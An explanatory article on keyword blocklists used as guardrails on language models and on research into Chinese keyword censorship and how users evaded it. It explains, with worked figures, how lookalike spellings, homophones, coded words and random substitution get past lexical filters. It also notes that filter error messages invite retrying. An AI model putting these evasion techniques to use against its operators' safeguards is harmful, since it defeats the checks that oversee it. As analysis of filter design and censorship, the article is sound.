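# What the history of keyword censorship evasion predicts for keyword filters on language models

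## What a keyword filter does and where it sits in an AI service

A keyword filter blocks or flags text that contains certain words or strings of characters, regardless of what the text means. Its blocklist is the list of words, strings and combinations it looks for. For more than twenty years, governments have run keyword filters on web traffic, chat programs and social media, and commercial platforms have used them against profanity, spam and abuse. People have tried to get past them with words that sound alike, coded names, pictures of text and altered spellings. Companies now place the same kind of filter around language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT. A keyword filter used this way is a lexical guardrail. "Guardrail" is the industry's word for a check outside the model, and "lexical" means that the check works on words.

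The basic technique has changed little in that time. A computer checks whether one string of characters matches another, without interpreting what the writer meant. This makes keyword filters fast, cheap to run and easy to inspect, but it also causes their errors.

### From text to decision

A typical filter works in three steps. The first is normalisation, which turns variant spellings and lookalike characters into one standard form. The simplest version changes capitals to small letters and drops punctuation. A more thorough one also strips accents, deletes spaces or invisible characters that a writer has put inside a word, and replaces a zero with the letter o, or a Cyrillic letter with the Latin letter it resembles. Any variant that normalisation doesn't change remains a different string, so "b0mb" won't match "bomb" unless somebody has written a rule that links them.

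The filter then compares the text with the blocklist, and the choice of matching rule matters a great deal. For example, a user might ask a chatbot a harmless question, "How do I make Bath Bombs?", when the operator wants to stop questions about explosives.

| Matching rule | Blocklist entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substring, without normalisation | bomb | No match: the text has a capital B |
| Whole word, after normalisation | bomb | No match: the word in the text is "bombs" |
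| Substring, after normalisation | bomb | Match, inside "bombs" |
| Pattern with an optional ending | bomb or bombs | Match |
| Exact phrase | pipe bomb | No match |
| Combination of substrings | make + bomb | Match |
| Combination of substrings | bomb + airport | No match |

The question is equally innocent in every row, and where it passes, it does so by accident. The whole-word rule misses it because "bombs" is plural, and would miss a question about pipe bombs for the same reason. The substring rule catches the plural, but it also catches "Bombay" and "bombastic". A combination rule, which triggers only when several listed terms appear together, can reduce false matches, but "make" is so common that requiring it hardly helps here. Pairing "bomb" with "airport" lets the bath bomb question through, but also lets through any harmful request that doesn't mention an airport. Written Chinese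 has no spaces between words, so a filter must guess where each word begins and ends before it can match whole words.

All of these rules appear in current products. *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot-building service, describes a filter that matches only whole words and ignores case and punctuation. If "crypto" is on the list, "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" trigger the filter, but "cryptography" does not. *Keyword Filter*, a manual page for the small guardrail program OpenGuard, describes support for regular expressions (patterns that cover many spellings at once) and a combination rule that requires all the listed keywords to be present instead of any one of them.

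In the last step, the filter blocks the whole text, masks the matching part and lets the rest through, flags the text for a log or a human reviewer, or passes it on unchanged. OpenGuard has a mode for each of the first three actions. LiteLLM, software that passes requests on to models from different companies, lets an operator combine them. Its sample configuration masks email addresses but blocks any message that contains the word "confidential". According to a note in the configuration, the word marks sensitive internal information, but the rule would also block an employee's message asking whether the conversation was confidential.

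### Misses, false alarms and precision

That employee's question is a false alarm, a harmless text that the filter stops. A miss is a text that the filter was meant to stop but didn't. Overblocking refers to all of a filter's false alarms and who bears them. Precision is the share of flagged texts that the filter was meant to stop. If a filter flags 100 texts and was meant to stop 30 of them, its precision is 30 percent. Precision doesn't measure misses, because it counts only flagged texts.

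Adding entries to a blocklist usually reduces misses but raises false alarms, and a filter can do very well on one measure and poorly on the other. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a blocklist used to filter texts related to biological risk out of a language model's training data, not its conversations. The researchers drew candidate terms from 15,231 relevant papers and had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, confirm that each term on its own was related to biological risk. The final list of 6,178 terms caught about 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch. But only 58 percent of the documents it flagged were of the targeted kind in one set of results, and 44 percent in the other.

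The terms partly explain this. They include "immune complexes", "subclinical case" and "viral assembly", which any immunologist or virologist might routinely write. The researchers kept a term if papers of the targeted kind made up at least 40 percent of its occurrences, so up to 60 percent could be in other biology papers. Specialists had also built this blocklist carefully, for a technical field with a distinctive vocabulary. Keywords are less distinctive in everyday language, and precision falls further when harmful texts are a small part of the traffic.

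### Filter, classifier and refusal

A user's question to an AI service can go unanswered for several reasons. An input filter may check the user's text before it reaches the model. If the filter blocks the text, the model never receives it. Otherwise, the model writes a reply, which an output filter may check before the user sees it. An output filter can therefore block a reply to a question that contained no listed word, if the reply itself contains one.

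An operator can filter both input and output with either a keyword filter or a semantic classifier, a trained model that classifies text by its meaning in context instead of by listed words. Microsoft's cloud service for AI models, Foundry, relies mainly on classifiers. According to Microsoft, these check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at adjustable levels of severity, and for other risks such as attempts to manipulate the model. They can scan the user's input and the model's final response. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software, they can also scan the instructions sent to a tool and the data it returns. The operator chooses whether a detection only adds a label or also blocks the text.

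In a refusal, the model itself declines to answer because of its training, with no outside filter involved. Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* shows both filtering and refusal. Learners send three messages to the model GPT-4.1 under the default classifiers. A request for help with a getaway from a bank robbery may return an error because the filter has blocked it. A request for an offensive joke about Scotsmen may get through the filter, only for the model to "self-censor". The question "What should I do if I cut myself?" gets a normal answer. When learners raise the filters to their strictest setting, that question may fail because a classifier can classify it as a reference to self-harm. These are outcomes Microsoft tells learners to expect, not measured rates, but they show that classifiers also raise false alarms. They do so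 by misjudging meaning, which keyword filters don't assess.

A keyword filter is easier for an operator to change than the model's own refusals, because the operator only has to add a line to a list. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, a new blocklist term takes about five minutes to take effect, according to Microsoft. Changing what a model refuses usually requires more training or new instructions, with side effects that are hard to foresee.

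### Word lists in the large cloud services

Many companies that offer a chatbot rent the model from a cloud provider and configure the safeguards there, so the providers' manuals are a good guide to what is in use today. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest providers, both include word lists among their safeguards.

AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter in Amazon's Bedrock service that checks prompts and replies for exact matches. A customer can turn on a ready-made list of profanities, which Amazon keeps up to date, and can add up to 10,000 custom entries of no more than three words each. The customer can set the filter separately for prompts and replies, either to block the text and show a prepared message or only to report the match. Amazon's examples of what to list are profanity, offensive or inappropriate content, and the names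 of competitors and products. Names suit a word list unusually well because a company that does not want its chatbot to mention a rival can block the name itself, with little need to interpret the text around it.

Microsoft's version also allows up to 10,000 entries per list, and each entry can be an exact term or a regular expression of up to 1,000 characters. In the settings Microsoft describes, the operator turns blocklists on separately for the input and output filters and can choose a prebuilt English profanity list, custom lists or both. The feature is in preview and works only with OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft considers the classifiers sufficient for most moderation and presents blocklists as a supplement for terms specific to one customer's use. Its configuration guide nonetheless includes both the profanity list and the custom list among the filter categories.

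When a prompt contains a listed term, the service blocks it and returns an error to the customer's application, with a message advising the sender to modify the prompt and retry. This advice is as useful to someone trying to get around the list as it is to someone who has triggered a false alarm. When a reply contains a listed term, it breaks off where the term appears, and the application has to handle the fragment. In Microsoft's sample record of such a case, the classifiers rate the exchange "safe" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, even though the word list cut off the reply. The two checks run independently, so a text can pass one and fail the other.

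Manuals like these show that the filters exist and how they work, but not how many customers turn them on or what those customers put on their lists.

### China's standard for generative AI

In China, national standards cover the use of word lists around language models. The current standard is GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued jointly in April 2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard covers services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public, and is aimed mainly at those able to shape public opinion or mobilise people.

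The standard's main text requires providers to filter all training data and lists keywords first among the methods. Once the model is in use, providers must check what users type with "keywords, classification models, and other means" and must announce that they will take measures such as suspending service for users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" information. If the model runs on the user's own device, the provider must also use "technologies such as keyword libraries" to review the model's output, and must update the library regularly when the device is online. The standard probably mentions keyword libraries specifically for devices because a word list is small and works without a connection.

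The often-quoted figures come from an appendix, labelled "for reference", on preparing a safety assessment. It describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least weekly. Each of eight political and public-order risks, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, should have at least 200 keywords, and each of nine kinds of discrimination at least 100. Those quotas total 2,500, so the provider can distribute the other 7,500 required entries as it likes. The Chinese library's minimum size of 10,000 entries is also the maximum for a Bedrock customer's custom list.

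The keyword library covers 17 of the standard's 31 risks. Under the appendix, classification models should cover all 31, including trade secrets, defamation and privacy, which seem hard to capture in a list of words. The appendix describes the library as a tool for assessing training data and generated content. It does not state that the same 10,000 entries must screen live conversations, although a provider with such a list has an obvious reason to use it there.

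The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025*, an entry in a tracker of AI rules, also classifies it that way. But it has more force than "recommended" suggests, because it supports the procedure for filing and registering AI services with the authorities. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in the Chinese industry.

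The figures were already in the standard's forerunner, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) released on 29 February 2024. They were part of the main text, but with the verb "should", and provisions with that verb did not count towards the overall result of an assessment. The 2024 document also called for measures such as suspending users after three violations in a row or five in a day, whereas the 2025 standard lets the provider set the threshold.

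The 2025 appendix also describes how to assess each safeguard. The model should decline at least 95 percent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. For the check on user input, assessors review the technical documentation to confirm that a detection mechanism exists, and they confirm that the provider has published its rules for repeat offenders. That part of the assessment sets no limit on misses or false alarms.

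## How real blocklists grow, spread and go out of date

Companies and governments rarely publish their blocklists. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from researchers who extracted the lists from Chinese apps or sent test messages and noted which failed to arrive. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has done much of this work, often with computer scientists from the University of New Mexico. The studies cover chat programs, live-streaming apps, mobile games and China's national web filter, and some followed the same lists for months or years.

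### How researchers obtain the lists

A company can run a keyword filter either in the app on the user's device or on its own servers. If the app does the matching, it has to contain or download the blocklist, and a researcher who takes the app apart can read every entry. If a server does the matching, the list never leaves the company, and researchers can only send messages and see which ones arrive.

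In *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China* (2013), Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues directly read the keyword lists of two chat programs, TOM-Skype (the version of Skype for the Chinese market) and Sina UC (from the internet company Sina). They worked out from the program code where each program downloaded its lists and how it decrypted them. They then downloaded the lists every day from April 2011 (TOM-Skype) and August 2011 (Sina UC) until the end of January 2013, collecting 88 lists with 4,256 different keywords.

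Extracting a blocklist reveals entries that no outsider would think to test, such as the street corner where organisers had planned a protest. It also shows when entries were added and removed, and it exposes mistakes. One TOM-Skype list grew from a single keyword to 1,134 copies of it, then went back to a single copy the next day.

But a list doesn't show how many messages it stopped, or what else the company filters on its servers. In September 2012, Sina cut four of Sina UC's five lists to a single keyword each. Crandall and colleagues thought it implausible that a Chinese company had given up censorship, and suggested that Sina might have started monitoring messages on the server instead. The apps that allow this kind of study may also be unusual. TOM-Skype had about 2.1 million daily users while QQ, the market leader, had 190.3 million, and the researchers knew of no other Chinese chat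 program that still filtered messages in the app.

WeChat, China's dominant chat app, filters messages on its servers. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) tested 26,821 keywords from other apps' lists in WeChat group chats, and only 174, or 0.6 percent, triggered blocking. WeChat's own list may have been longer, because the test could only find terms that another company had also listed. In 2013 WeChat warned the sender of a blocked message, but by 2016 it dropped the message without notice, so the researchers had to compare both ends of the conversation.

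Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020), in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, reduced this dependence on other companies' lists by testing news articles. They sent the text of articles about the Communist Party's 19th National Congress, held in October 2017, to a WeChat group. When a message failed to arrive, they repeatedly cut it in half and discarded whatever wasn't needed to trigger the filter, until only the exact terms were left. The method can find rules that nobody has seen on another list, but only if an article in the sample triggers them. It also shows only when researchers discovered a rule, which may be long after WeChat added it.

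### Similar topics, different words

Chinese companies' blocklists have little in common, which suggests that the government does not give every company the same list. TOM-Skype and Sina UC shared only 138 keywords, 3.2 percent of the total. Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues found a similar lack of overlap in four live-streaming apps (*Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, 2015), whose lists together held 17,547 different keywords. The main list of the largest app, YY, had more than 13,000 entries, while GuaGua's had 58. All four apps' lists covered sexual content, the names of Communist Party officials and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, but mostly with different keywords.

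The government's filter differs from the companies' lists too. China's national web filter, known as the Great Firewall, inspects unencrypted web traffic that crosses the border and breaks the connection when it detects a listed term. In *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?*, Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) sent 16,475 terms from chat-app blocklists across the border in web requests, and the firewall blocked about 8 percent of them. The researchers had picked the terms they thought most likely to be sensitive from a collection of about 63,200, so the share for the full collection would probably be lower.

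These comparisons count only identical strings, so they overstate how much the lists differ. If two companies block the same rumour under different wordings, it doesn't count as overlap. Even so, the differences are too large for a single official list to explain, and the researchers attribute them to the way Chinese law works. The state holds companies liable for what their users write, but defines the banned content in broad phrases such as "disrupting social order and stability". It also sends instructions about particular events. Each company then has to decide which words to block.

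The penalties give companies a reason to put too many keywords on their lists, because a company can lose its licence for missing banned content, while blocking a harmless message usually does no more than annoy a user. In 2014, during a campaign against online pornography, the authorities fined Sina 5.1 million yuan and temporarily revoked some of its licences. Game companies also have to submit their keyword lists to regulators, according to Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017).

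WeChat's behaviour before the 2017 congress fits this explanation. Ruan and colleagues found 42 rules that blocked neutral references to party policy, such as the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. They extracted these rules from articles by Xinhua, the state news agency, whose coverage the authorities had told other media to follow. The government had no obvious reason to want WeChat to block these references.

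Companies also use the lists to block mentions of competitors. In February 2015 YY added the web address of a rival, bobo.com, and Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016) reports competitors' names among the blocked keywords on live-streaming apps. Amazon suggests blocking competitors' names with its word filter for language models.

### Copying between companies

Some companies avoid the work of writing a blocklist by reusing an old one. GuaGua's list was almost identical to one that came with Sina UC in about 2004, with a single keyword added. Both of GuaGua's founders had worked on the software that became Sina UC. GuaGua didn't download updates, so in 2015 it was filtering messages with a list about eleven years old.

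Chat and streaming apps could not provide enough lists to show how common this is, so Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata turned to mobile games, which often filter player names and chat. For *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games* (2017), they searched the installation files of 836 games for words that a Chinese blocklist would probably contain, such as "falun", and for programmers' labels such as "blacklist" and "forbid". They found 132 lists in 113 games. A second search, of 574 games from selected publishers and developers, produced 167 lists from 129 games. Together, the two searches yielded 183,111 different keywords.

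The researchers measured how similar each pair of lists was and tested what predicted the similarity. Games of the same genre did not have more similar lists, and neither did games whose makers were based in the same city. Games that regulators had approved at around the same time had somewhat similar lists in the first search, but not in the second. Only a shared publisher or developer predicted similarity in both searches. The correlations were 0.15 and 0.21 for publishers and 0.17 and 0.23 for developers, where 1 is a perfect match. These correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak and leave most of the variation between lists unexplained.

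Developers seem to matter more than publishers. Lantern, an online collection of findings from censorship research, reports that the correlation for publishers fell to about 0.05 and 0.06 once the researchers allowed for shared developers. When they allowed for shared publishers instead, the correlation for developers stayed higher, at about 0.10 and 0.13. This suggests the list usually comes from the programmers who build the game.

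Formatting errors show where some programmers got their lists. According to Lantern, several lists contained codes for special characters from a different file format, as happens when someone pastes text from one kind of file into another. The researchers traced one error, a doubled backslash, to a QQ blocklist that leaked in 2004. QQ's owner had left that list unencrypted, so anyone could read it in the program files. Developers apparently shared such lists through bulletin boards and old web applications, and some entries were still in games thirteen years later.

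Copying could also explain the one piece of evidence for central distribution. Citizen Lab's *根据相关法律法规和政策,部分搜索结果未予显示* (2013), whose title is the notice that Chinese sites show when they hide search results, reports that some very specific keywords appeared on several services' lists and suggests that a higher authority may have sent them out. But two companies that copied from the same leaked list would also share odd entries. A new and very specific keyword that reached several unrelated lists within a few days would be better evidence of an official instruction.

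### Additions after events, some fast and some late

Blocklists tend to gain political keywords after news events, but the delay can be less than a day or several months. On 19 December 2012, Chinese state media reported the arrest of 500 people linked to a religious group, the Church of Almighty God. TOM-Skype's operators added four related keywords that day and four more the next. In March 2012, they took three days to add 24 keywords about a Ferrari crash that had killed a senior official's son. But after a train crash near Wenzhou killed 40 people in July 2011, they added no new keywords for eight months. They then added nine, shortly after the vice-premier whom many had criticised for the rescue operation received a new post.

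The keywords about the Ferrari and the train arrived on the same day, 21 March 2012. So did 50 about Bo Xilai, a prominent politician whom the party had just dismissed, and nine about a Tibetan monk's self-immolation and the protests that followed. The operators seem to have added keywords in batches that covered several stories, including old ones. If so, the delay depended partly on when someone next updated the list.

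They also had few or no working keywords for some important events. TOM-Skype had only four keywords about the 18th Party Congress of November 2012, which brought Xi Jinping to power, and all four were added in May 2011. A censorship dispute at the newspaper *Southern Weekly* in January 2013 led to street protests and to blocking on Weibo, Sina's microblogging service, but neither TOM-Skype nor Sina UC listed any keywords about it. When anti-Japanese protests spread in September 2012, TOM-Skype's operators added keywords but encrypted them in an obsolete format that the app couldn't use. They repeated the error the next day and still hadn't fixed it more than four months later.

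Companies can prepare their blocklists for scheduled events. Ruan and colleagues found an unusually large number of new WeChat rules on 14 October 2017, four days before the 19th Party Congress opened. Citizen Lab's *Censored Commemoration* (2019) covers the months before the 30th anniversary of 4 June 1989, when the army killed protesters in Beijing. Between January and May 2019, YY added 306 keywords about the killings and their commemoration. Citizen Lab's examples all date from the last four days of May and include "thirtieth anniversary", "marathon team" and the location of a car park in Hong Kong. Such terms are useful to a censor for a few weeks, because the next anniversary has a different number and its commemoration may have different venues.

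Knockel and colleagues checked the live-streaming lists every hour in early 2015 and recorded 21 updates to YY's main list in 14 weeks, most of them in response to scams rather than politics. They saw no updates to Sina Show's list in more than nine weeks. Weekly updates, as in China's standard for generative AI, would therefore have been normal for YY but a big change for Sina Show. Game lists seem to have been updated even more slowly. According to Lantern, they lacked keywords for events from 2016 and 2017 that chat apps were blocking at the time, and only about 5 percent of a sample of their keywords concerned events of any kind.

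### How long entries last

Researchers have measured removals less often than additions, and the results depend heavily on the kind of entry.

| Filter and entries | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| YY, titles of Christian songs | April 2015 | YY removed them after 7 days |
| WeChat, a rule about a protest in Lianyungang | August to November 2016 | WeChat released it within about three months |
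| WeChat, names of congress delegates | September to October 2017 | WeChat released nearly all within two days |
| WeChat, all rules found about the 2017 congress | September 2017 to September 2018 | WeChat released 402 of 531 |
| TOM-Skype, lists for two groups of older versions | April 2011 to January 2013 | First and last lists shared 3 and 9 percent of their combined entries |
| Great Firewall, terms blocked in 2014 | 2014 to 2020 | 78 of 451 still consistently blocked |

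A month after the congress ended, WeChat had lifted only 38 percent of the congress rules that researchers had found. By the following September, it had lifted 76 percent. Ruan and colleagues report that a rule stayed in force for 96 days on average. The true figure is probably higher, since 129 rules were still in force when testing ended and some had probably been in force before it began. WeChat unblocked the delegates' names so quickly that the researchers suspect it had blocked them by mistake.

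The remaining rules mostly blocked criticism of Xi Jinping or references to struggles within the party leadership. But some no longer served a purpose. WeChat still blocked speculation about whether a senior leader, Wang Qishan, would step down from the party's top committee, although the congress had settled the question almost a year earlier.

The Great Firewall figures cover a longer period, about six years, after which 17 percent of the terms were left. The paper's abstract puts the share replaced at over 85 percent, slightly more than these counts imply. The loss was probably uneven, but a steady loss would have removed about a quarter of the remaining terms each year. Most of the surviving terms relate to the government's permanent concerns, such as the 1989 protests, software for getting around censorship, and foreign broadcasters like Radio Free Asia. Terms about passing controversies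 had gone, and new ones, including terms about COVID-19, had appeared.

Rambert and colleagues also repeated their tests every week for a month, and saw a median of 440 additions and 680 removals a week on a list of about 1,200 terms. Much of this apparent turnover probably came from differences between network routes and from the firewall's unreliability, since it failed to act on as many as a quarter of the requests that should have triggered it. A real change to a national list should be visible from both of their test computers, but the one in Guangzhou recorded only one or two changes in the whole month, while the one in Pittsburgh recorded almost 1,000 in some weeks.

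These results show that large, closely supervised filters do drop old entries, but smaller companies often leave them in. In 2015, Sina Show's main program file contained a list of 1,224 keywords, of which the software used only 108. The rest were probably left over from earlier versions. Keeping old entries takes little effort, and an employee who deletes one takes a small risk that it is still needed.

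The topic of 4 June is an exception, because companies keep blocking it whatever is in the news. Citizen Lab found keywords about it on every Chinese social media platform it had studied except GuaGua. An old entry on a permanent topic like this can still be useful. The vocabulary does change from year to year, including the coded words that users invent and companies then add to their lists.

### From single words to combination rules

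Many entries on the early chat lists were single words or short phrases, and some were extremely broad. TOM-Skype's surveillance list, which triggered a report to the company instead of blocking the message, included "Internet" and "Chinese person". WeChat used combination rules much more. Of the 174 entries Citizen Lab found in 2016, 79 were combinations and 95 were phrases. Weibo users had already reported a combination of "smash" and "car" in 2012, and the Great Firewall blocked most of its listed terms only if the word "search" was also in the request. Nobody has followed a single list as it changed from words to combinations, so the evidence for a shift comes from comparing different products in different years.

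Keyword combinations let a company block a story while leaving its ordinary words usable. A chat app can hardly block every mention of the president, but it can block messages that contain his name, "strongman politics" and the name of the congress. The terms can appear anywhere in the message and in any order, so the rule still ignores meaning. In one test, Citizen Lab sent a message about having a birthday on June 4, being a student and reading a book about democracy movements. WeChat blocked the message because it contained all three terms of a rule, though the app allowed each term on its own.

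Companies also end up with many narrow rules, because they need a new one for each new story, and most of these rules rarely match anything. Ruan and colleagues estimated how much each of the 531 congress rules blocked by multiplying the frequencies of its terms in their sample of articles by each other and by the number of days the rule was in force. By this estimate, 66 of the rules did about 95 percent of the blocking. The calculation treats the terms as independent, but words from the same story tend to occur together, so it probably understates the effect of longer combinations. Even so, the gap between the 66 rules and the rest is so wide that a better estimate would be unlikely to close it.

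The Great Firewall shows a similar concentration. Rambert and colleagues looked for the shortest strings that would explain why it had blocked 1,221 terms from chat apps, and found that 68 were enough. One of them, the two characters for "six four" (June 4), accounted for more than half of the blocked terms. The length of a blocklist is therefore a poor guide to how much it blocks, and two companies can cover the same topic with lists of very different sizes. The researchers found only six WeChat rules on sensitive dates, including June 4, but these were broad and had the highest average estimated impact of any category. YY had 3,132 keywords about June 4 alone, almost a fifth of its list.

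## Replacing the word: homophones, lookalike spellings and coded names

Blocklists about June 4 are long partly because people have found many ways to write the date. On 3 June 2013, Jason Q. Ng took terms about the 1989 killings from the TOM-Skype and Sina UC blocklists, searched for them on Weibo, and found 71 that the site blocked. About half of the terms on his list, which Citizen Lab published in *Censoring a Commemoration* (2013), are versions of the date. They include Roman numerals, circled digits, "six四" (四 is the character for "four"), "61 three days later" (three days after 1 June) and "May 35th".

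These substitutes differ in how much of the original word they keep, which determines what a keyword filter can do about them. A lookalike spelling keeps the word but writes it with unusual characters. A homophone keeps the sound. A coded word keeps neither, so readers must already know what it means or work it out from context.

| Substitution | Example | What it shares with the original | What a keyword filter can do |
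|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike spelling | ⑥④ for 64 | Appearance | Normalise the text, then match as usual |
| Homophone | "river crab" for "harmony" | Sound | Match by sound or list the substitutes, and stop some harmless texts too |
| Coded word | "May 35th" for June 4 | Only the meaning | List it once somebody has noticed it |

### Undoing a million spellings with twenty rules

Suppose a listed word has six letters, and a writer can type each one in four forms: lowercase, capital, a digit that resembles it, or a similar letter from another alphabet. That gives 4⁶ = 4,096 spellings. The writer can also leave each of the five gaps between letters empty or fill it with a dot or a space, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations of gaps and 4,096 × 243 = 995,328 spellings in total. An Amazon Bedrock customer, whose custom list can hold 10,000 entries, would need almost a hundred full lists to cover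 this one word.

Normalisation does the same job with 20 rules. Eighteen replace the three unusual forms of each letter with the standard one, and the other two delete dots and spaces. All 995,328 spellings then become the same string, so the blocklist needs only one entry for them. A fifth form of one letter would add 248,832 spellings, but the operator would need only one more rule, which would also work for every other listed word that contains the letter.

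These rules only catch unusual forms that somebody has anticipated, and they can create new false alarms. For example, a filter that deletes spaces will find "bomb" in "club ombudsman". None of the 20 rules helps with a coded word like "May 35th", because normalising it doesn't produce "June 4".

The companies behind the chat programs seem to have listed many lookalike spellings individually. The terms Ng took from their blocklists include "six.4" and "six*4", as well as two versions of 64 in circled or bracketed characters. In "8qb4", the letters q and b stand for 9 and 6, which makes 8964, or 4 June 1989. Another entry splits the formal characters for six and four into their left and right halves and writes each half as a separate character. Weibo may have listed all these variants too, or it may have normalised what users typed, but a blocked search looks the same from outside in either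 case.

### Homophones and the ordinary words they resemble

Chinese has many homophones because it has far more characters than syllables. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) reports 12,166 characters but only 419 sounds, ignoring tone, in a sample of Weibo posts, an average of at least 29 characters per sound. The number of possible spellings multiplies with each syllable, as it does with each lookalike letter. ChinaGeeks' *Grass Mud Horses* (2009), a blog post about a well-known pun, gives about 25 homophones for "grass" and over 60 for "mud", which makes roughly 1,500 ways to write those two syllables.

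A filter can undo these substitutions too, by converting every character to its pronunciation and matching that. But this is much less precise, because the homophones are often words that people need. For example, users adopted "river crab" (*héxiè*) as a substitute for "harmony" (*héxié*), which had become slang for censorship. A filter that ignores tone treats the two as the same word and blocks posts about actual river crabs, while a filter that takes tone into account misses the substitution.

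The number of false alarms depends on what else the substitute can mean. One phrase on the 2013 list consists of the characters for "bottle", "oppose", "deer" and "die", which together sound roughly like "redress June Fourth". Hardly anyone would write that sequence by accident, so a company can block it with almost no false alarms. Blocking "river crab" would cause many more, because people also use the term for the animal.

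### An experiment with random homophones

Once many people use the same homophone, a censor can add it to the blocklist. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues therefore tested a program that varied the homophone. It ranked the candidates by how common their characters were in ordinary posts, then picked one of the top 20 at random. Homophones made of common characters are easier to read, and blocking them causes more false alarms because those characters are more likely to appear together in harmless posts. The program also shortened substitutes for long terms to two or three characters to make false alarms more likely.

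The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and replaced the words they believed had caused the censorship. They then posted both versions from 12 new accounts and checked every minute for 48 hours to see which were still visible.

| Outcome | Original wording | With homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Posts submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually within 48 hours | 31 | 177 |
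| Average time before individual removal | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |
| Gone after 48 hours for any reason | 226 | 239 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

According to the paper's abstract, posts with homophones stayed up three times as long as the originals. That comparison covers only the 31 originals and 177 altered posts that Weibo removed individually. Another 195 originals and 62 altered posts disappeared in other ways, probably mostly because Weibo blocked or froze six of the 12 accounts. After 48 hours, 54 percent of the originals and 55 percent of the altered posts were still visible, and the researchers found no significant difference in how many had disappeared.

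Weibo rejected only seven of the original posts at the moment of posting, and ten of the altered ones. The researchers suggest that the censors were lenient because the new accounts had no followers and many of the stories were old. If so, the homophones had little keyword filtering to evade, and the experiment is a weak test of how well they would work against a strict filter.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many altered posts never became visible. Its table implies 32, but its text gives 46. Compared with the 56 original posts that never became visible, the difference would be statistically significant with 32 but not with 46.

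To test whether people could still understand the posts, the researchers hired 22 Chinese speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three people read each altered post, knowing that homophones had replaced some of the words. For 605 of the 608 posts, most readers reported no difficulty understanding the content. But they correctly guessed all the original words in only 30 percent of readings, and at least half in 60 percent. Someone can follow the gist of a post about a corrupt official without working out who the official is, so it is generous to call this near-complete understanding. However, the test was harder than ordinary use, because the readers didn't follow the people who had written the posts and some of the news was years old.

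Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues then estimated how hard it would be for Weibo to block the substitutes. In a sample of 11.7 million ordinary posts, they found an average of 5,510 false matches per censored keyword. At 100 million posts a day, roughly Weibo's volume at the time, that would be about 47,000 false matches a day for each keyword. For all 422 keywords in the study, it would be nearly 20 million, or a fifth of all posts. If human reviewers checked the matches instead, at 50 posts a minute, each keyword would take more than 15 hours of work a day. All 422 would take about 6,600 hours, which would require more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts.

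These estimates are rough. The total of 20 million counts a post several times if it contains substitutes for several keywords, so the share of posts affected would be smaller. But the paper's procedure divides the matches by the number of homophones, which suggests that 47,000 is the figure for one average substitute, and blocking all 20 would cause more false alarms for each keyword. The calculation also assumes that users replace all 422 keywords at random, which would require many of them to install a program.

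### Altered terms on Weibo in 2013

Without such a program, people tend to settle on a few substitutes that others recognise. In *Tweeting Under Pressure* (2013), Chen, Zhang and Wilson studied this among 280,250 Weibo users, found by starting from seven politically active celebrities. From 30 March to 13 May 2013, they collected 36.5 million posts and many more comments. They identified 37 trending topics, and two native speakers searched the main vocabulary of each for altered terms. The researchers excluded any term that users had written more than 100 times before the topic began. Eleven topics contained new altered terms, and some had as many as five.

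Between 63 and 97 percent of posts and comments on the two most heavily censored topics contained altered terms, depending on the group of users. The first topic was an official in Lushan county whom users ridiculed for his expensive watch after an earthquake, and Weibo censored 82 percent of the posts about him. The second was a Beijing taxi driver who claimed to have met President Xi Jinping, and Weibo censored 36 percent of those posts. Altered terms were rare in moderately censored topics, and the third most censored topic, rumours about bird flu, had none.

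In the two most censored topics, users began altering terms almost as soon as the discussion started, without waiting for the censors. In the taxi topic, the driver's name and the substitutes were equally popular at first. About ten hours after Weibo started to censor posts with the name, use of the substitutes rose sharply. Chen and colleagues caution that this is a single case and that something else may have caused the rise. Few individuals switched forms, since only about 9 percent used both. The balance shifted because people who joined later mostly chose the substitutes.

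Some of this probably had little to do with evasion. The altered terms include "Beijing taxi driver" and "Lushan county party secretary", which many people would write because they didn't know the man's name. "Brother Watch-print", a nickname for the Lushan official, mocks him and also conceals who he is. Most of the text in the study came from comments, which Chen and colleagues never saw Weibo censor for their content, apart from spam and malicious links. Users may still have wanted to be safe, or may have picked up the words from other people. In two uncensored topics, users invented altered terms as jokes.

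A filter could undo some of the substitutions in the study in more than one way. In posts about a young woman's death, some users replaced one character of her name with a similar-looking one. Chen and colleagues classify this as a lookalike, but the two characters are also pronounced the same, so matching by sound would work too. Neither method would recover Xi Jinping's name from "crown prince".

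### From joke to sensitive word

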